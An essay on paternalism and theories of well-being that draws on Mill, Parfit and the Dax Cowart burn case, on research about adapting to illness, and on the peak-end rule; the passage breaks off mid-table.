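# Claiming to serve a person's interests while ignoring how that person wants to live

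## How a claim about someone's good can leave the person out

People who interfere in somebody else's life often say they are doing it for that person's own good. The claim appeals to well-being, or welfare, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Suppose a retired fisherman of 78 still takes a small boat out alone most mornings. His daughter fears he will drown, and sells the boat while he is in hospital for a week. She tells him that he will be safer, that his hands will hurt less, and that by spring he will be happier than he has been for years because he will see more of his grandchildren. All of this may be true, but she did not ask him how he wants to live. He knows the risk, has arranged his life around the sea, and would rather take the risk than stay ashore.

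The same form of argument turns up in medicine, law, economics and aid. A helper, meaning anyone who acts or proposes to act for another's good, finds a measure of welfare by which the person gains, and a time horizon (the period being counted) over which the gains exceed the losses. The helper leaves out the person's way of living, meaning the aims, attachments, beliefs and habits by which he has chosen to live and by which he judges his life. The argument is still sometimes a good one. If the hull were rotten and the father did not know it, hardly anyone would object to his daughter hiding the engine key until she had told him.

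### Paternalism and Mill's objection to it

Philosophers call what the daughter did paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for it. The act must interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy, the helper must do it without the person's consent, and the helper must do it only because he or she believes it will improve the person's welfare or in some way promote the person's interests, values or good. The sale of the boat meets all three, but other cases are less clear. Dworkin is unsure, for instance, whether a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from her suicidal husband limits his liberty at all.

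The word "only" is also a problem, because people rarely act for one reason. Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) mentions a Rhode Island court that upheld a motorcycle helmet law because injured riders might have to be supported with public money, a reason that concerns the public rather than the riders. The condition about the helper's beliefs is very broad. Welfare, interests, values and good are different things, and a helper meets the condition by believing that the act promotes any one of them. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023) uses a definition closer to what the daughter did wrong, under which a helper can be paternalistic by acting with indifference to the person's values as well as by acting against them.

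John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use compulsion on an adult to prevent harm to others, but never merely because it would make that adult better off or happier. Dworkin reconstructs the argument as starting from the premise that restraint is an evil, so whoever proposes it has to justify it. When conduct affects only the person himself, protecting others cannot justify restraint, so the only possible justification left is his own good. But compulsion either fails to advance his good or does more harm than the good is worth, so his own good never justifies it.

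The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that compulsion fails. Mill reasoned that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and care more about the outcome. Outsiders have to work from general presumptions, which may be wrong and are easy to misapply even when they are right. James Fitzjames Stephen objected that there was no proof that most adults know and pursue their interests so well that nobody could improve matters by force. H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill had given the average person the psychology of a middle-aged man with settled desires, a description that fits the fisherman fairly well. Dworkin agrees with these critics that compulsion can sometimes be justified on this score, since stopping someone from driving without a seat belt may be a smaller evil than letting him do it.

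Mill's other argument does not depend on how well people choose. He wrote that a man's own way of laying out his existence is the best "because it is his own mode", not because of any merit in the plan. Dworkin reads this as a claim about what it is to be an autonomous agent, for whom choosing is good in itself, even when the choice is unwise. On this argument, the daughter wrongs her father even if he turns out happier. Mill did allow exceptions. He would not let a man sell himself into slavery, and when writing more generally about government intervention, he doubted people's judgement when they decide irrevocably, before any experience, what will be best for them in the distant future. That doubt applies at least as strongly to someone who makes such a decision for another person.

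Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, narrowed the dispute by distinguishing soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalists would interfere only when a choice is not voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalists would sometimes override a fully voluntary choice. Mill's example was a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him, so a soft paternalist holds him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still means to cross, even in order to die, the soft paternalist would let him, but a hard paternalist might still stop him.

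Besides asking whether a choice is voluntary, we can ask whether the mistake in it concerns means or ends. Dworkin calls people weak paternalists if they would correct only mistakes about means. They would restrain a man who jumps from a window expecting to float to the ground, but not a man who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Strong paternalists would restrain both. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who proposed nudging people towards better choices, also limit themselves to means by promising to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The fisherman has made no mistake about the sea, so selling his boat was both hard and strong paternalism.

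### Four accounts of what is good for a person

The daughter needs some account of well-being to claim that her father is better off. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted these accounts into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories, and some philosophers have since argued for adding life satisfaction. None of these theories by itself gives anyone permission to act. Dworkin writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that any sensible view has to separate good done to people with their consent from good thrust upon them. But a helper's account of well-being still determines what the helper has to consider, and therefore what the helper can overlook.

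Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well for the person living it. In the simplest version, which Heathwood (2010) gives in *Welfare*, a pleasure is worth more the more intense it is and the longer it lasts, and a life is as good for someone as its balance of pleasure over pain. A helper who relies on this can ignore everything that makes no difference to how the person feels. If the daughter tells her father that a storm took the boat, and he grieves less than he would have over the truth, then on this view the lie was good for him. Parfit recounts that Freud, near the end of his life, refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria. A simple hedonist has to say that the drugs would have been better for him. What Parfit calls preference-hedonism avoids this by counting an experience as better when the person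 prefers it. It implies that Freud was better off without the drugs, but also that the father is no worse off for the lie, since he cannot feel that he was deceived.

Desire theorists say that what is best for someone is whatever would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. Most versions of the theory count the lie about the storm as bad for the father, because he wants not to be deceived, whether or not he ever finds out. But a helper could still use the theory to justify acting against a person's wishes, depending on which desires count. Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug that gives neither pleasure nor pain, but leaves you every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he supplies for life. If we add up all your fulfilled desires, he has made your life go better, although you never wanted the addiction and always regret it. He responds by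 counting only global desires, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole.

Other desire theorists count only what a person would want if he knew the facts and appreciated them properly, since someone who wants to drink a glass of acid because he thinks it is water does not benefit from getting what he wants. Heathwood objects that someone who hates caviar might love it if he were better informed, but giving it to him now does him no good. A helper who appeals to these ideal desires can ignore what the person actually wants, and can always say that he would agree if he understood.

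On the life-satisfaction theory, someone's life goes well to the extent that he judges it to be going well as a whole. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) explains that there seems to be room for such a theory because hedonists build on feelings and desire theorists on wants, while none of the usual theories builds in the same way on what we think. Survey researchers commonly ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. A helper who relies on the rating can ignore how the person's days feel and how he reached his judgment. A year after the sale, the father may answer 8 because life ashore suits him or because he has stopped expecting much. If his daughter asks only then, she also misses how he would have judged a life without the boat before the sale. The theory is also of little use for someone who cannot judge life as a whole, such as a small child.

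Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for us whether or not we want them. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. One argument for this view uses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit adds that the man could have made great progress in applied mathematics, and it is hard to believe that counting grass is then the best life for him. But a helper who goes by a list can ignore the person's complete indifference to what is on it. Heathwood describes a carpenter who finds the highest intellectual activity hollow and is much happier at his trade and playing softball after work. Going through the motions of studying organic chemistry would surely do nothing for him. There is also no agreed scale for weighing the listed goods against one another,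 so a helper can let health outweigh freedom in one case and not in the next. Lists can protect people too, though. Parfit's list of bad things includes betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity, and a daughter who took those seriously would have had to count them against the sale.

### Railton's requirement

The American philosopher Peter Railton argued in 1986 that whatever is intrinsically valuable for someone must be linked to something that person would find at least somewhat "compelling or attractive" if he were "rational and aware". To suppose that it might fail to engage him in this way, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, gives the example of Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to insist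 that work, family and faith are good for Ann anyway because they are good for most people.

The requirement is weaker than it first appears, partly because of its condition that the person be rational and aware. On Railton's own theory, as Zhuang (2025) summarises it in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, something is good for a person if an idealised version of him, fully rational and fully informed, would want his actual self to desire it. So the daughter can reply that her father, suitably idealised, would want himself to want dry land. It is also unclear how close the connection has to be. On the usual reading, a thing is good for someone only if he values it. Fanciullo rejects this because infants, cats and dogs do not seem able to value anything, yet things plainly go well or badly for them. Fanciullo proposes requiring only some positive feeling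 in connection with the thing.

Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that every theory of well-being has to allow that people can be alienated from their own good. In his example, John thinks that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When one of his mundane desires comes true, he insists that it did nothing for him. A desire theorist must answer that John is mistaken and that, if he makes this mistake all the time, he is substantially cut off from what is good for him. The example shows that people can be wrong about their own welfare, but John is wrong only if the desire theory is right. A doctor who reasoned this way about a patient's religion would be assuming the point in dispute. Alwood himself finds it plausible that nothing can be good for a person who is completely alienated from it.

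### Choosing when to stop counting

Two people who agree on how to measure well-being can still disagree about whether to assess it at a particular time or across a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry notes that some philosophers hold that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that gets worse, even when the totals are equal. We will set that view aside and suppose that happiness comes in points that can be added.

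Intervention A adds 2 points a month for 3 months and then costs 1 point a month for 33 months. Over the first 3 months the total is +6, and over all 36 it is 6 − 33 = −27. Intervention B costs 4 points a month for 6 months and then adds 1 point a month for 60. That makes −24 after half a year and −24 + 60 = +36 by the end. The running totals, if A has no further effect after its 36 months, are these:

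| Months counted | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +6 | −12 |
| 6 | +3 | −24 |
| 9 | 0 | −21 |
| 30 | −21 | 0 |
| 36 | −27 | +6 |
| 66 | −27 | +36 |

A helper who picks the horizon afterwards can call both A and B beneficial, A because it helps now and B because it helps in the end. But no single horizon supports both, since A is a net benefit only if we stop counting before the end of month 9, and B only if we count past month 30. Somebody who had settled on two years in advance would have rejected both, and somebody who always counted every effect would have accepted B and rejected A. Choosing a horizon or measure because it supports an act one already favours is selective justification. The daughter does this if she defends the sale by how happy her father will be in the spring and then, if he is less happy than she predicted, by the years still to come. Her father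 may also have his own view about the horizon. At 78, he may care more about the next two summers than about the decade after them.

A choice among measures gives the helper the same freedom. Suppose there are k independent measures, each equally likely to count for or against an act. The chance that they all count against it is (1/2)^k, so the chance that at least one counts for it is 1 − (1/2)^k. This is 75% for two measures and about 94% for four, so a helper with four measures to choose from could nearly always defend an act that was as likely to do harm as good.

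Real measures are correlated, so the true figure is lower. People in less pain, for example, tend to sleep better and rate their lives more highly. If all the measures always agreed, the chance of finding a favourable one would be 50%, however many there were. But if two measures move in opposite directions, as the short-run and long-run ones do in A and B, the helper is sure to find something favourable.

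### False predictions, convenient measures and rejected ones

A claim to be acting for someone's good can go wrong in three easily confused ways. The first is that the helper makes a false prediction. Father and daughter might agree that his happiness next year is what counts, but she might be mistaken about how happy he will be. He might end up sitting indoors, seeing the grandchildren no more than before, and missing the harbour. Evidence can settle this kind of disagreement, at least in principle, and Mill's point about who knows the father's feelings best is directly relevant to it.

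A helper who chooses a measure to fit a conclusion may cite only correct figures. Intervention A does add 6 points in three months, but the helper would have cited something else if those months had gone badly, so the figure played no part in the decision. More accurate figures would not fix this, because the helper would still pick the ones that fit the conclusion.

A helper can avoid both of these faults and still use a measure that the person rejects. Suppose the daughter has always put safety first, in her own life and his, and said so before she sold the boat. Suppose also that her father does live longer. He may still deny that the extra years make his life better if he has to spend them ashore, and more data would not settle their disagreement. Ben-Moshe describes a physician who gives blood products to a Jehovah's Witness during an operation, despite the patient's refusal on religious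 grounds, because such beliefs are mistaken by their society's standards. The prediction that blood will help the patient survive may be sound. The case of Dax Cowart, a burn patient whose doctors treated him against his will and who was later happy, is difficult for a similar reason.

Ben-Moshe calls the physician's act external paternalism, because the standard comes from outside the patient's own outlook, and compares it with the case of Mr R., a 42-year-old paralysed from the neck down by a fall from a horse. Mr R. has full decision-making capacity, meaning that he can understand and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice, and he asks to have his ventilator disconnected. Two years earlier, with just such an accident in mind, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse his request can say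 that she is holding him to his own values. Ben-Moshe thinks this kind of interference is easier to justify, especially if the person could come to accept the standard by thinking it over. That seems right, but the intern still has to decide whether to believe what Mr R. said in health or what he says now, and she can make that choice selectively too.

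## A burn patient treated against his will who was later happy

In July 1973 Dax Cowart, a 25-year-old former Air Force pilot, went with his father to look at some land in East Texas. Propane had leaked from a pipeline near where they parked, and a spark set off an explosion when they tried to start the car. His father died on the way to hospital. The fire burned about two thirds of Cowart's body, blinded him and cost him most of his fingers. For more than a year he told the people treating him to stop and let him die, but they continued the treatment. In *Confronting Death*, a public conversation from November 1996, Cowart discussed the case with Robert Burt, a legal scholar who had written about it.

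The treatment consisted of disinfecting baths, skin grafts and the removal of dead tissue, and Cowart later compared it to being skinned alive. His mother consented to it. Parsi and Winslade write in *Why Dax's Case Still Matters* that one rehabilitation doctor accepted his refusal, but his mother and his attorney then took him against his will to a burn unit in Galveston. Almost a year after the explosion, doctors called in a psychiatrist, Robert White, hoping he would declare Cowart incompetent. White found him "not in the least incompetent or mentally ill", and a second psychiatrist agreed, but the treatment continued.

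Cowart was deeply depressed when he left hospital, and he tried to end his life in the years that followed. By his own account, life didn't become really worth living until seven years after the explosion. Winslade writes in *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)* that the depression lasted nearly ten years. Cowart dated the improvement to 1980, when White helped him to sleep properly. He went on to take a law degree, practise law, write poetry and learn karate, and in 1996 he said that he was happier than most people. But for decades he also maintained that if the same thing happened again, and he knew how it would turn out, he would still want to be free to refuse treatment and die.

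### What his later happiness answers

Cowart gave two reasons for refusing treatment. The main one was pain, which was worse than anything he had thought possible. He had assumed that doctors would never let a patient suffer like that, and he later found out that they could have done much more to relieve it. The other reason, which he called a distant second, was that he expected to be blind and disfigured, unable to use his hands and perhaps never able to walk. He told his mother that he would only be able to sit on a street corner and sell pencils. In 1996 he freely admitted that he had been wrong about what his life would be like.

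Cowart's later happiness shows that the forecast was mistaken, but it has little bearing on his refusal to endure the pain. He knew the pain would eventually stop, but he was not willing to bear it until then. That reason for refusing treatment did not depend on a prediction about his later life, so being happy afterwards could not prove it wrong.

A simple hedonist would answer that the pain counts against the treatment, but that the good years outweighed it. Suppose that the first seven years were equally bad, and that the 39 from 1980 to his death in 2019 were equally good. The total is then positive as long as a bad year was less than about 5.6 times (39 ÷ 7) as bad as a good year was good, which may be true. But if we had stopped counting in 1979, the treatment would have been wrong by the same method, and nobody on the burn ward could have known which total would turn out to be relevant.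 The calculation also compares forced treatment in agony only with death, although the doctors had other options.

One episode suggests that the doctors could have offered Cowart treatment he would accept. The director of the burn ward wanted to operate on his fingers, and Cowart refused because earlier surgery on his hands had hurt so much. A medical student who visited him every day asked him why, and then asked whether he would agree if somebody guaranteed to keep him out of pain. Cowart said he would consider it. The director then promised as much pain medication as he could give without endangering Cowart's life, Cowart agreed to the operation, and the director kept his word. For months the two sides had argued about whether Cowart should live or die, when some of what he was refusing was treatment that hurt that much.

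Pain was at least a large part of Cowart's refusal, and it was the part that the doctors could have done something about. He consented to the operation once pain relief was on offer, and at the time his own lawyer, who would not help him stop the treatment, told the doctors that it was ridiculous not to do more about his pain. But we should not make too much of one operation. Burt read out a passage from the 1974 interview with White in which Cowart said that blindness was a big factor and that he did not want to go on "as a blind and a cripple". Cowart ranked pain first more than twenty years later, when he knew that his other reason had rested on a mistake, and people's memories of their motives can shift to fit what they have since learned. Even in 1996 he said only that, with less pain and much better professional support, he could perhaps have been persuaded.

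### How well people predict life with illness or disability

Cowart's mistake about his future is common. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) compared 49 dialysis patients, whose blood a machine had to filter three times a week because their kidneys had failed, with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. Whenever it beeped, at random moments through the day, they rated their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy group 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Asked to imagine life on dialysis, the healthy group predicted an average mood of −0.38, on the unpleasant side of the scale.

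The patients also misjudged a life they were not living. They estimated that they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the average that healthy people reported. So someone who has adapted to an illness can misjudge how much better his life would have been without it.

Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part in the study, although those who declined gave similar ratings on a short questionnaire. The researchers did not follow anyone from health into illness, and the patients had already been on dialysis for an average of more than three years. A weekly average can also hide bad stretches. *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease* reports a heavier symptom burden on dialysis days than on other days, and *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue*, which draws on 156 patients from the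 same trial, reports that many of them had worse fatigue and mood after a session. Neither result contradicts the finding about average mood. Dialysis, during which patients can usually read or watch television, is also very different from what Cowart went through.

Patients might also rate their lives highly because they have lowered their standards, or because they want to put on a brave face. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe tests of both possibilities. In one, callers asked people with Parkinson's disease how satisfied they were with life, telling half that the call came from their own clinic and the other half only that it came from university researchers. The two groups gave similar answers. In another, people with diabetes or emphysema rated their own illness alongside 26 other circumstances, such as a long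 commute or quadriplegia. They used the scale much as healthy people did, but ranked their own illness as less bad than healthy people ranked it. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that the adaptation is mostly real.

Even so, they think happiness alone is a poor guide to welfare. In one study they asked patients with a colostomy, a surgical opening through which the bowel empties into a bag, to imagine that they had ten years left to live. The patients' moods were similar to other people's, but the median patient would give up 18 months of that time to have normal bowels again. In another experiment, the researchers had people think about how their feelings about past events had faded. This led them to expect a better quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg, but did not significantly change how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions.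 People care about what they can do as well as how they feel, so a patient could accurately predict that he would be cheerful in a wheelchair and still think the life a bad one for him.

Adaptation also depends on the details of the condition. *Happily Hopeless*, by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, followed colostomy patients for six months from the week after surgery. Those with permanent colostomies adapted, while those who might have theirs reversed did not. A doctor who tells a patient that people get used to these things is reporting an average across conditions and people, and Cowart took seven years to adapt.

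There is less evidence from burn survivors. *Getting Past Dax* (Gerrek 2018) describes interviews that Brewster and colleagues held with patients two to nine years after fires that had burned an average of 61% of their bodies. All thought it unrealistic to expect them to have given informed consent at the time of the injury. None thought that withdrawing life support would have been right in their own case, and all were comfortable with the decisions others had made for them in intensive care. Two thought that withdrawal was the patient's decision, but they wanted doctors to discourage it. Gerrek also cites a follow-up by Moi and colleagues (2006), which found that burn survivors had impaired general health but thought their quality of life was good.

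Brewster's study included only six people, all of whom gave contented answers. Even if they were a random sample of survivors, that result would be compatible with nearly four in ten survivors being discontented. If 61% of survivors were content, six chosen at random would all be content about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for calling a result surprising. The six were not a random sample, and nobody can interview the patients who died, including any who died after weeks of treatment they did not want.

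Gerrek wants readers to hear from Andrea Rubin as well as Cowart. A car fire burned 58% of Rubin's body in 2014, and doctors kept her sedated for about two months. Her friends pleaded with the team to let her die, but her father consented to treatment. Rubin says that her friends were right about what she would have wanted, but that the team would still have been wrong to let her die. She also says that she could not have made a sound decision until weeks after the sedation ended, and she doubts that anyone with such injuries can at first. Cowart, however, went on refusing for more than a year, and two psychiatrists examined him and found him competent. Another difference is that Rubin's pain was well managed. Her case supports starting treatment in the first weeks, when nobody can tell what the patient would decide with a clear head, but it is much weaker support for ignoring his refusal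 in the tenth month.

### Approval after the event

Rubin approves of what was done to her, and some philosophers have argued that such approval can justify paternalism. Gerald Dworkin argued this about parents. In a passage that Chwang quotes, he calls a parent's restrictions "a wager" that the child will later recognise their wisdom, and he names the idea future-oriented consent. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extends the idea to paternalism in general and bases it on actual consent. On her account, the person may consent before or after the interference, and it can be enough that he would consent if asked.

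Judging the treatment by the patient's later approval leaves the verdict to the person whose life it is, so a doctor cannot simply announce that the patient is better off. But Joel Feinberg and others have objected that later approval is not consent and is closer to forgiveness. Consent gives someone permission to act, and a doctor deciding whether to act today cannot rely on permission that may arrive in seven years. A right to refuse treatment would protect nobody if it depended on how the patient felt afterwards.

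Cowart's own case is often taken to support the argument, but he did not give the approval it requires. In 1996, an audience member asked him whether he was glad that the doctors had fought his request to die. He said he was grateful to them for believing they were acting in his best interest, but he was not glad that they had forced treatment on him. He was glad to be alive, but thought that being alive did not settle whether they had been right. On Dworkin's view, the doctors bet that he would later approve of what they did, and he did not.

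C. L. Ten's *Weak Paternalism*, on The Victorian Web, offers Cowart's doctors a partial defence. If we pull someone back from an unsafe bridge and he condemns us for it, Ten thinks we were still justified as long as we did not know he would object, but that it would be wrong to stop him again. This is sensible, but it applies to people whose decisions are substantially impaired, and to interference that ends once they have made their wishes clear. Cowart's doctors learned early on that he objected to treatment, and they continued it for months.

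If a patient does later approve of forced treatment, the approval is hard to interpret because the treatment may have caused it. If Cowart had thanked his doctors, he would have done so after the treatment had kept him alive and years of blindness had changed him. We need not discard every judgement formed this way. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, discusses Holt, whose preferences form under pressure from an unjust society and within an unjust relationship. Raising a child forces Holt to pay attention to the work, and some of it comes to look different. The essay argues that preferences with this kind of history may still ground consent.

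A burn patient may likewise come to approve of his treatment because he discovers how much blind people can do. He did not know this on the ward, so it is reasonable to give weight to his new opinion. He might instead approve because he cannot bear to think that he suffered for nothing, or because he has given up hoping for anything better. Philosophers call a preference formed by adjusting to poor options an adaptive preference, and some think it is a weak guide to what is good for the person. The two kinds of approval can look the same from outside. Approval that a helper deliberately produces by changing the person is even weaker evidence that the help was good for him.

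The test is also biased, because a patient treated against his will may live to thank his doctors, but one who dies after they respect his refusal can neither thank nor blame them. A hospital that surveyed its former patients would therefore hear from people who were glad it had overruled them, but never from those who died because it respected their refusal.

Even sincere and well-informed approval would address only part of the complaint. Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* distinguishes two concerns about autonomy. Roughly, non-alienation is about whether someone's life fits his own deep commitments, and sovereignty is about who has the final say. Cowart came to live a life that he valued and recognised as his own, so the doctors did not leave him alienated in the long run. But he complained that they had taken a decision that belonged to him, and his later life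 does not undo that.

### The case for overriding him

If the patient's later approval cannot justify the treatment, a defender of the doctors can argue instead that saving someone's life is a good reason to act, whether or not he ever agrees. In *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, Grill (2010) attacks the opposing view that a person's own good is no reason at all to limit his liberty if his choice is voluntary enough. Grill accepts people's own view of what is good for them, but he objects to excluding a good reason before anyone has weighed it.

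Grill starts with a variation on Mill's bridge. A calm, intelligent and well-informed woman who wants to live is about to cross a bridge, but she has slightly misjudged its strength, which we have studied more thoroughly. Her choice is about as voluntary as choices get, and it will kill her. Grill thinks we should clearly stop her. If the anti-paternalist replies that her error makes the choice involuntary, then very few real choices are voluntary, and anti-paternalism will protect hardly anyone.

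Another case involves a stunt performer who fully understands the risks. Suppose her liberty is a reason of strength 10 against stopping her, the danger to a passer-by is a reason of strength 8 for stopping her, and the danger to her own health is one of strength 3. Together, the reasons for stopping her add up to 11 and outweigh her liberty. If we have to ignore the danger to her health, they add up to only 8, and we must let her endanger the passer-by. Yet she may agree with us about exactly how bad an injury would be for her. Grill finds it odd to treat that reason as worthless when she herself does not.

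The rest of his case concerns where to draw the line. Young teenagers have some autonomy and their liberty matters, but we sometimes coerce them for their own good after weighing their liberty against their welfare. Grill sees no reason to use a different method for adults. Voluntariness comes in degrees. If a patient's good counts fully just below some threshold of voluntariness and not at all just above it, giving him slightly more information could turn an overwhelmingly justified treatment into an overwhelmingly unjustified one. An anti-paternalist could avoid this jump by giving the patient's good less weight as his choice becomes more voluntary, but would then have to admit that it nearly always counts for something.

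Jason Hanna also denies that anything is distinctively wrong with paternalism. Cohen's *In Our Best Interest*, a review of Hanna's 2018 book of the same name, summarizes his view that advancing some of a person's interests is always a valid reason to intervene, and that intervention is permissible when it serves the person's best interest overall and wrongs no third party. Hanna argues that many familiar complaints are really about bad paternalism. If officials enforce drug laws in a discriminatory way, for example, we should object to the discrimination. He is also unpersuaded that paternalism insults people. We require adult students to hand in drafts, and we make laws to stop adults from treating others unjustly, without thinking that either practice denies their standing as persons.

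Hanna also thinks the line between soft and hard paternalism is unstable. Feinberg would let the state require motorcyclists to take a safety course before deciding whether to wear a helmet, because the course makes the decision more voluntary. But some riders do not want the course. If we may make them take it for their own good, we have accepted hard paternalism about the course, and it is not clear why we should reject it elsewhere. The same argument could apply to a doctor who makes a burn patient meet blind people who have jobs before she accepts his refusal.

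These arguments give the doctors a better case than the appeal to Cowart's gratitude did. Death is irreversible, he had almost no experience of disability, and people in his position are often wrong about what lies ahead. In these respects he resembles the woman on the bridge, but his case differs because of the pain. Grill assumes that we accept the person's own view of his good, and Cowart thought that no future was worth going through that pain to reach. He had not miscalculated, and he held the same view after he knew how his life had turned out. Grill also thinks that liberty sometimes outweighs even a strong reason based on welfare, and being held down for months of agonising treatment is about as serious a loss of liberty as medical care can involve. Hanna's test is also harder to pass than it looks, because the treatment that best served Cowart's interests would have included the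 pain relief he did not get.

In his reply to Hanna, Cohen agrees that Hanna is right if all that matters is whether people do what they have most reason to do. But he argues that someone's idea of a good life can reasonably include living by her own decisions and bearing the consequences, even when she decides badly. She can ask others not to count gains in her welfare when they decide what they may do to her without her consent. Cowart seems to have been this kind of person, and he said that real freedom has to include the right to make wrong choices. Cohen acknowledges that his reply may also rule out compulsory pension contributions and prescription-only medicines, at least where their only justification is the good of the people they bind. Many of us would give up some freedom to fail in return for those policies, but it does not follow that we would give it up on a burn ward, where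 we would lose so much more by doing so.

### Burt's request for time

Burt accepted that a competent patient has the right to refuse treatment, and he did not defend what the doctors had done. He was worried about how a doctor should respond when she first hears a refusal. He thought it wrong for her to say "OK" and leave. She should ask why, and if she disagrees she may argue with the patient, even strenuously. If the patient tells her it is none of her business, she should say that it is, because people shape one another's lives and their ideas of what a life can be. Burt pointed out that Cowart had been athletic and had come to the burn ward with beliefs about disability that he formed while able-bodied. It would take more than one conversation to find out whether those beliefs were true.

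So Burt wanted the doctor to be able to say "Give me time," as long as she used that time to get the pain under control, stay with the patient, and bring in people who could tell him what his life might be like. If she tried and could not relieve the pain, she should admit that she had failed and accept the patient's "enough" as final. Burt also admitted that a caregiver who refuses to give up on a patient is always acting partly for herself.

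Cowart said he would question a patient who wanted to die, ask whether better pain relief would change things, and describe his own recovery honestly, including how long it had taken. He was even willing to confront the patient. But he asked when the discussion would end, and who would decide that it had. "For me, one hour was an eternity," he said. In circumstances like his own, he would allow a day of discussion at most. He might allow a week or a month if the pain were less severe, and perhaps several months, but not years, if there were no pain or anything else so urgent.

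The disagreement is easy to miss because both men agreed that the patient makes the final decision. But if the doctor decides when the discussion is over, she can keep treating him for as long as she thinks he has not considered the matter properly, which may be until he agrees with her. For Cowart, each day of discussion would have meant another day of the baths. If the patient decides when the discussion is over, the doctor Burt describes can only ask for time, and the patient can refuse on the first day.

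A hospice nurse in the audience described a patient who had stopped all his medication except morphine and died. She had not been ready for him to die, but he had been, and they had talked a great deal beforehand. Burt agreed that they had reached the end of the discussion. He found the case easy because the nurse had not used those talks to delay anything. In harder cases, Cowart expected doctors to treat any maximum period for discussion as the normal one and let nobody go sooner. He was prepared to give up some of his autonomy for a better decision, but he did not know how a patient who had done so could still make others listen when he said that he had heard them out and the answer was no.

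His own experience gave him reason to worry. When he wanted to call a lawyer, the staff told him that there was no pay phone on the floor, that burn patients could not leave the ward, and that the phone at the nurses' station was for staff only. He dictated a letter for his uncle to a nurse, and the letter or a copy of it ended up in the doctor's file. White, whom the doctors had brought in to declare him incompetent, finally contacted a lawyer for him. The lawyer came down from Dallas, said that he would do what he could, and never got back to him.

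## Adding pain to a medical procedure so that it is remembered as milder

Cowart's doctors thought that his survival mattered more than his pain. In a routine bowel examination, doctor and patient may agree that the aim is to keep pain down, but the doctor may still have to choose between reducing the pain the patient feels and reducing the pain the patient remembers. If she adds a few mildly painful minutes at the end, the patient goes through more pain but is likely to remember the procedure as less painful.

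### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, paid 32 male students 10 dollars each to put their hands in cold water. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. Most students found the extra 30 seconds still painful, but distinctly less so. The researchers varied which trial came first. They had told the students at the start to expect three trials, and after the second they let each student choose which of the first two to repeat.

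Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial. During the trials, they had used a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and over the last 30 seconds of the long trial it fell by 2.65. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, five chose the long trial and six the short one. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten, but across both experiments 46 of 69 people, or two thirds, chose the long trial.

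Most of the students said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and they tended to say, wrongly, that it had been less cold at its worst. Fifteen either noticed no difference in length or thought the long trial was shorter. The students therefore do not seem to have decided that a better memory was worth the extra pain. One, after comparing the lengths, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake and doubt that any of the students would have kept his hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

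### Two ways to measure the same pain

The obvious way to measure an episode of pain is to rate every moment and add up the ratings. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) point out that such a sum follows the rule that adding moments of misery makes an experience worse, which seems as firm as a principle of logic. A simple hedonist has to use a measure like this.

When people look back on a painful episode, how bad they say it was depends mostly on its worst moment and its last one. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. Averaging the pain at those two moments predicts people's answers fairly well, and the length of the episode hardly matters.

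Suppose someone's pain stays at level 8 for 60 seconds and then stops. The sum is 60 × 8 = 480, and the peak-end score is 8, since the worst moment and the last are both 8. If we add 30 seconds at level 5, the sum rises by 150 to 630, but the peak-end score falls to (8 + 5) ÷ 2 = 6.5.

| | 60 seconds at 8 | The same, then 30 seconds at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over moments | 480 | 630 |
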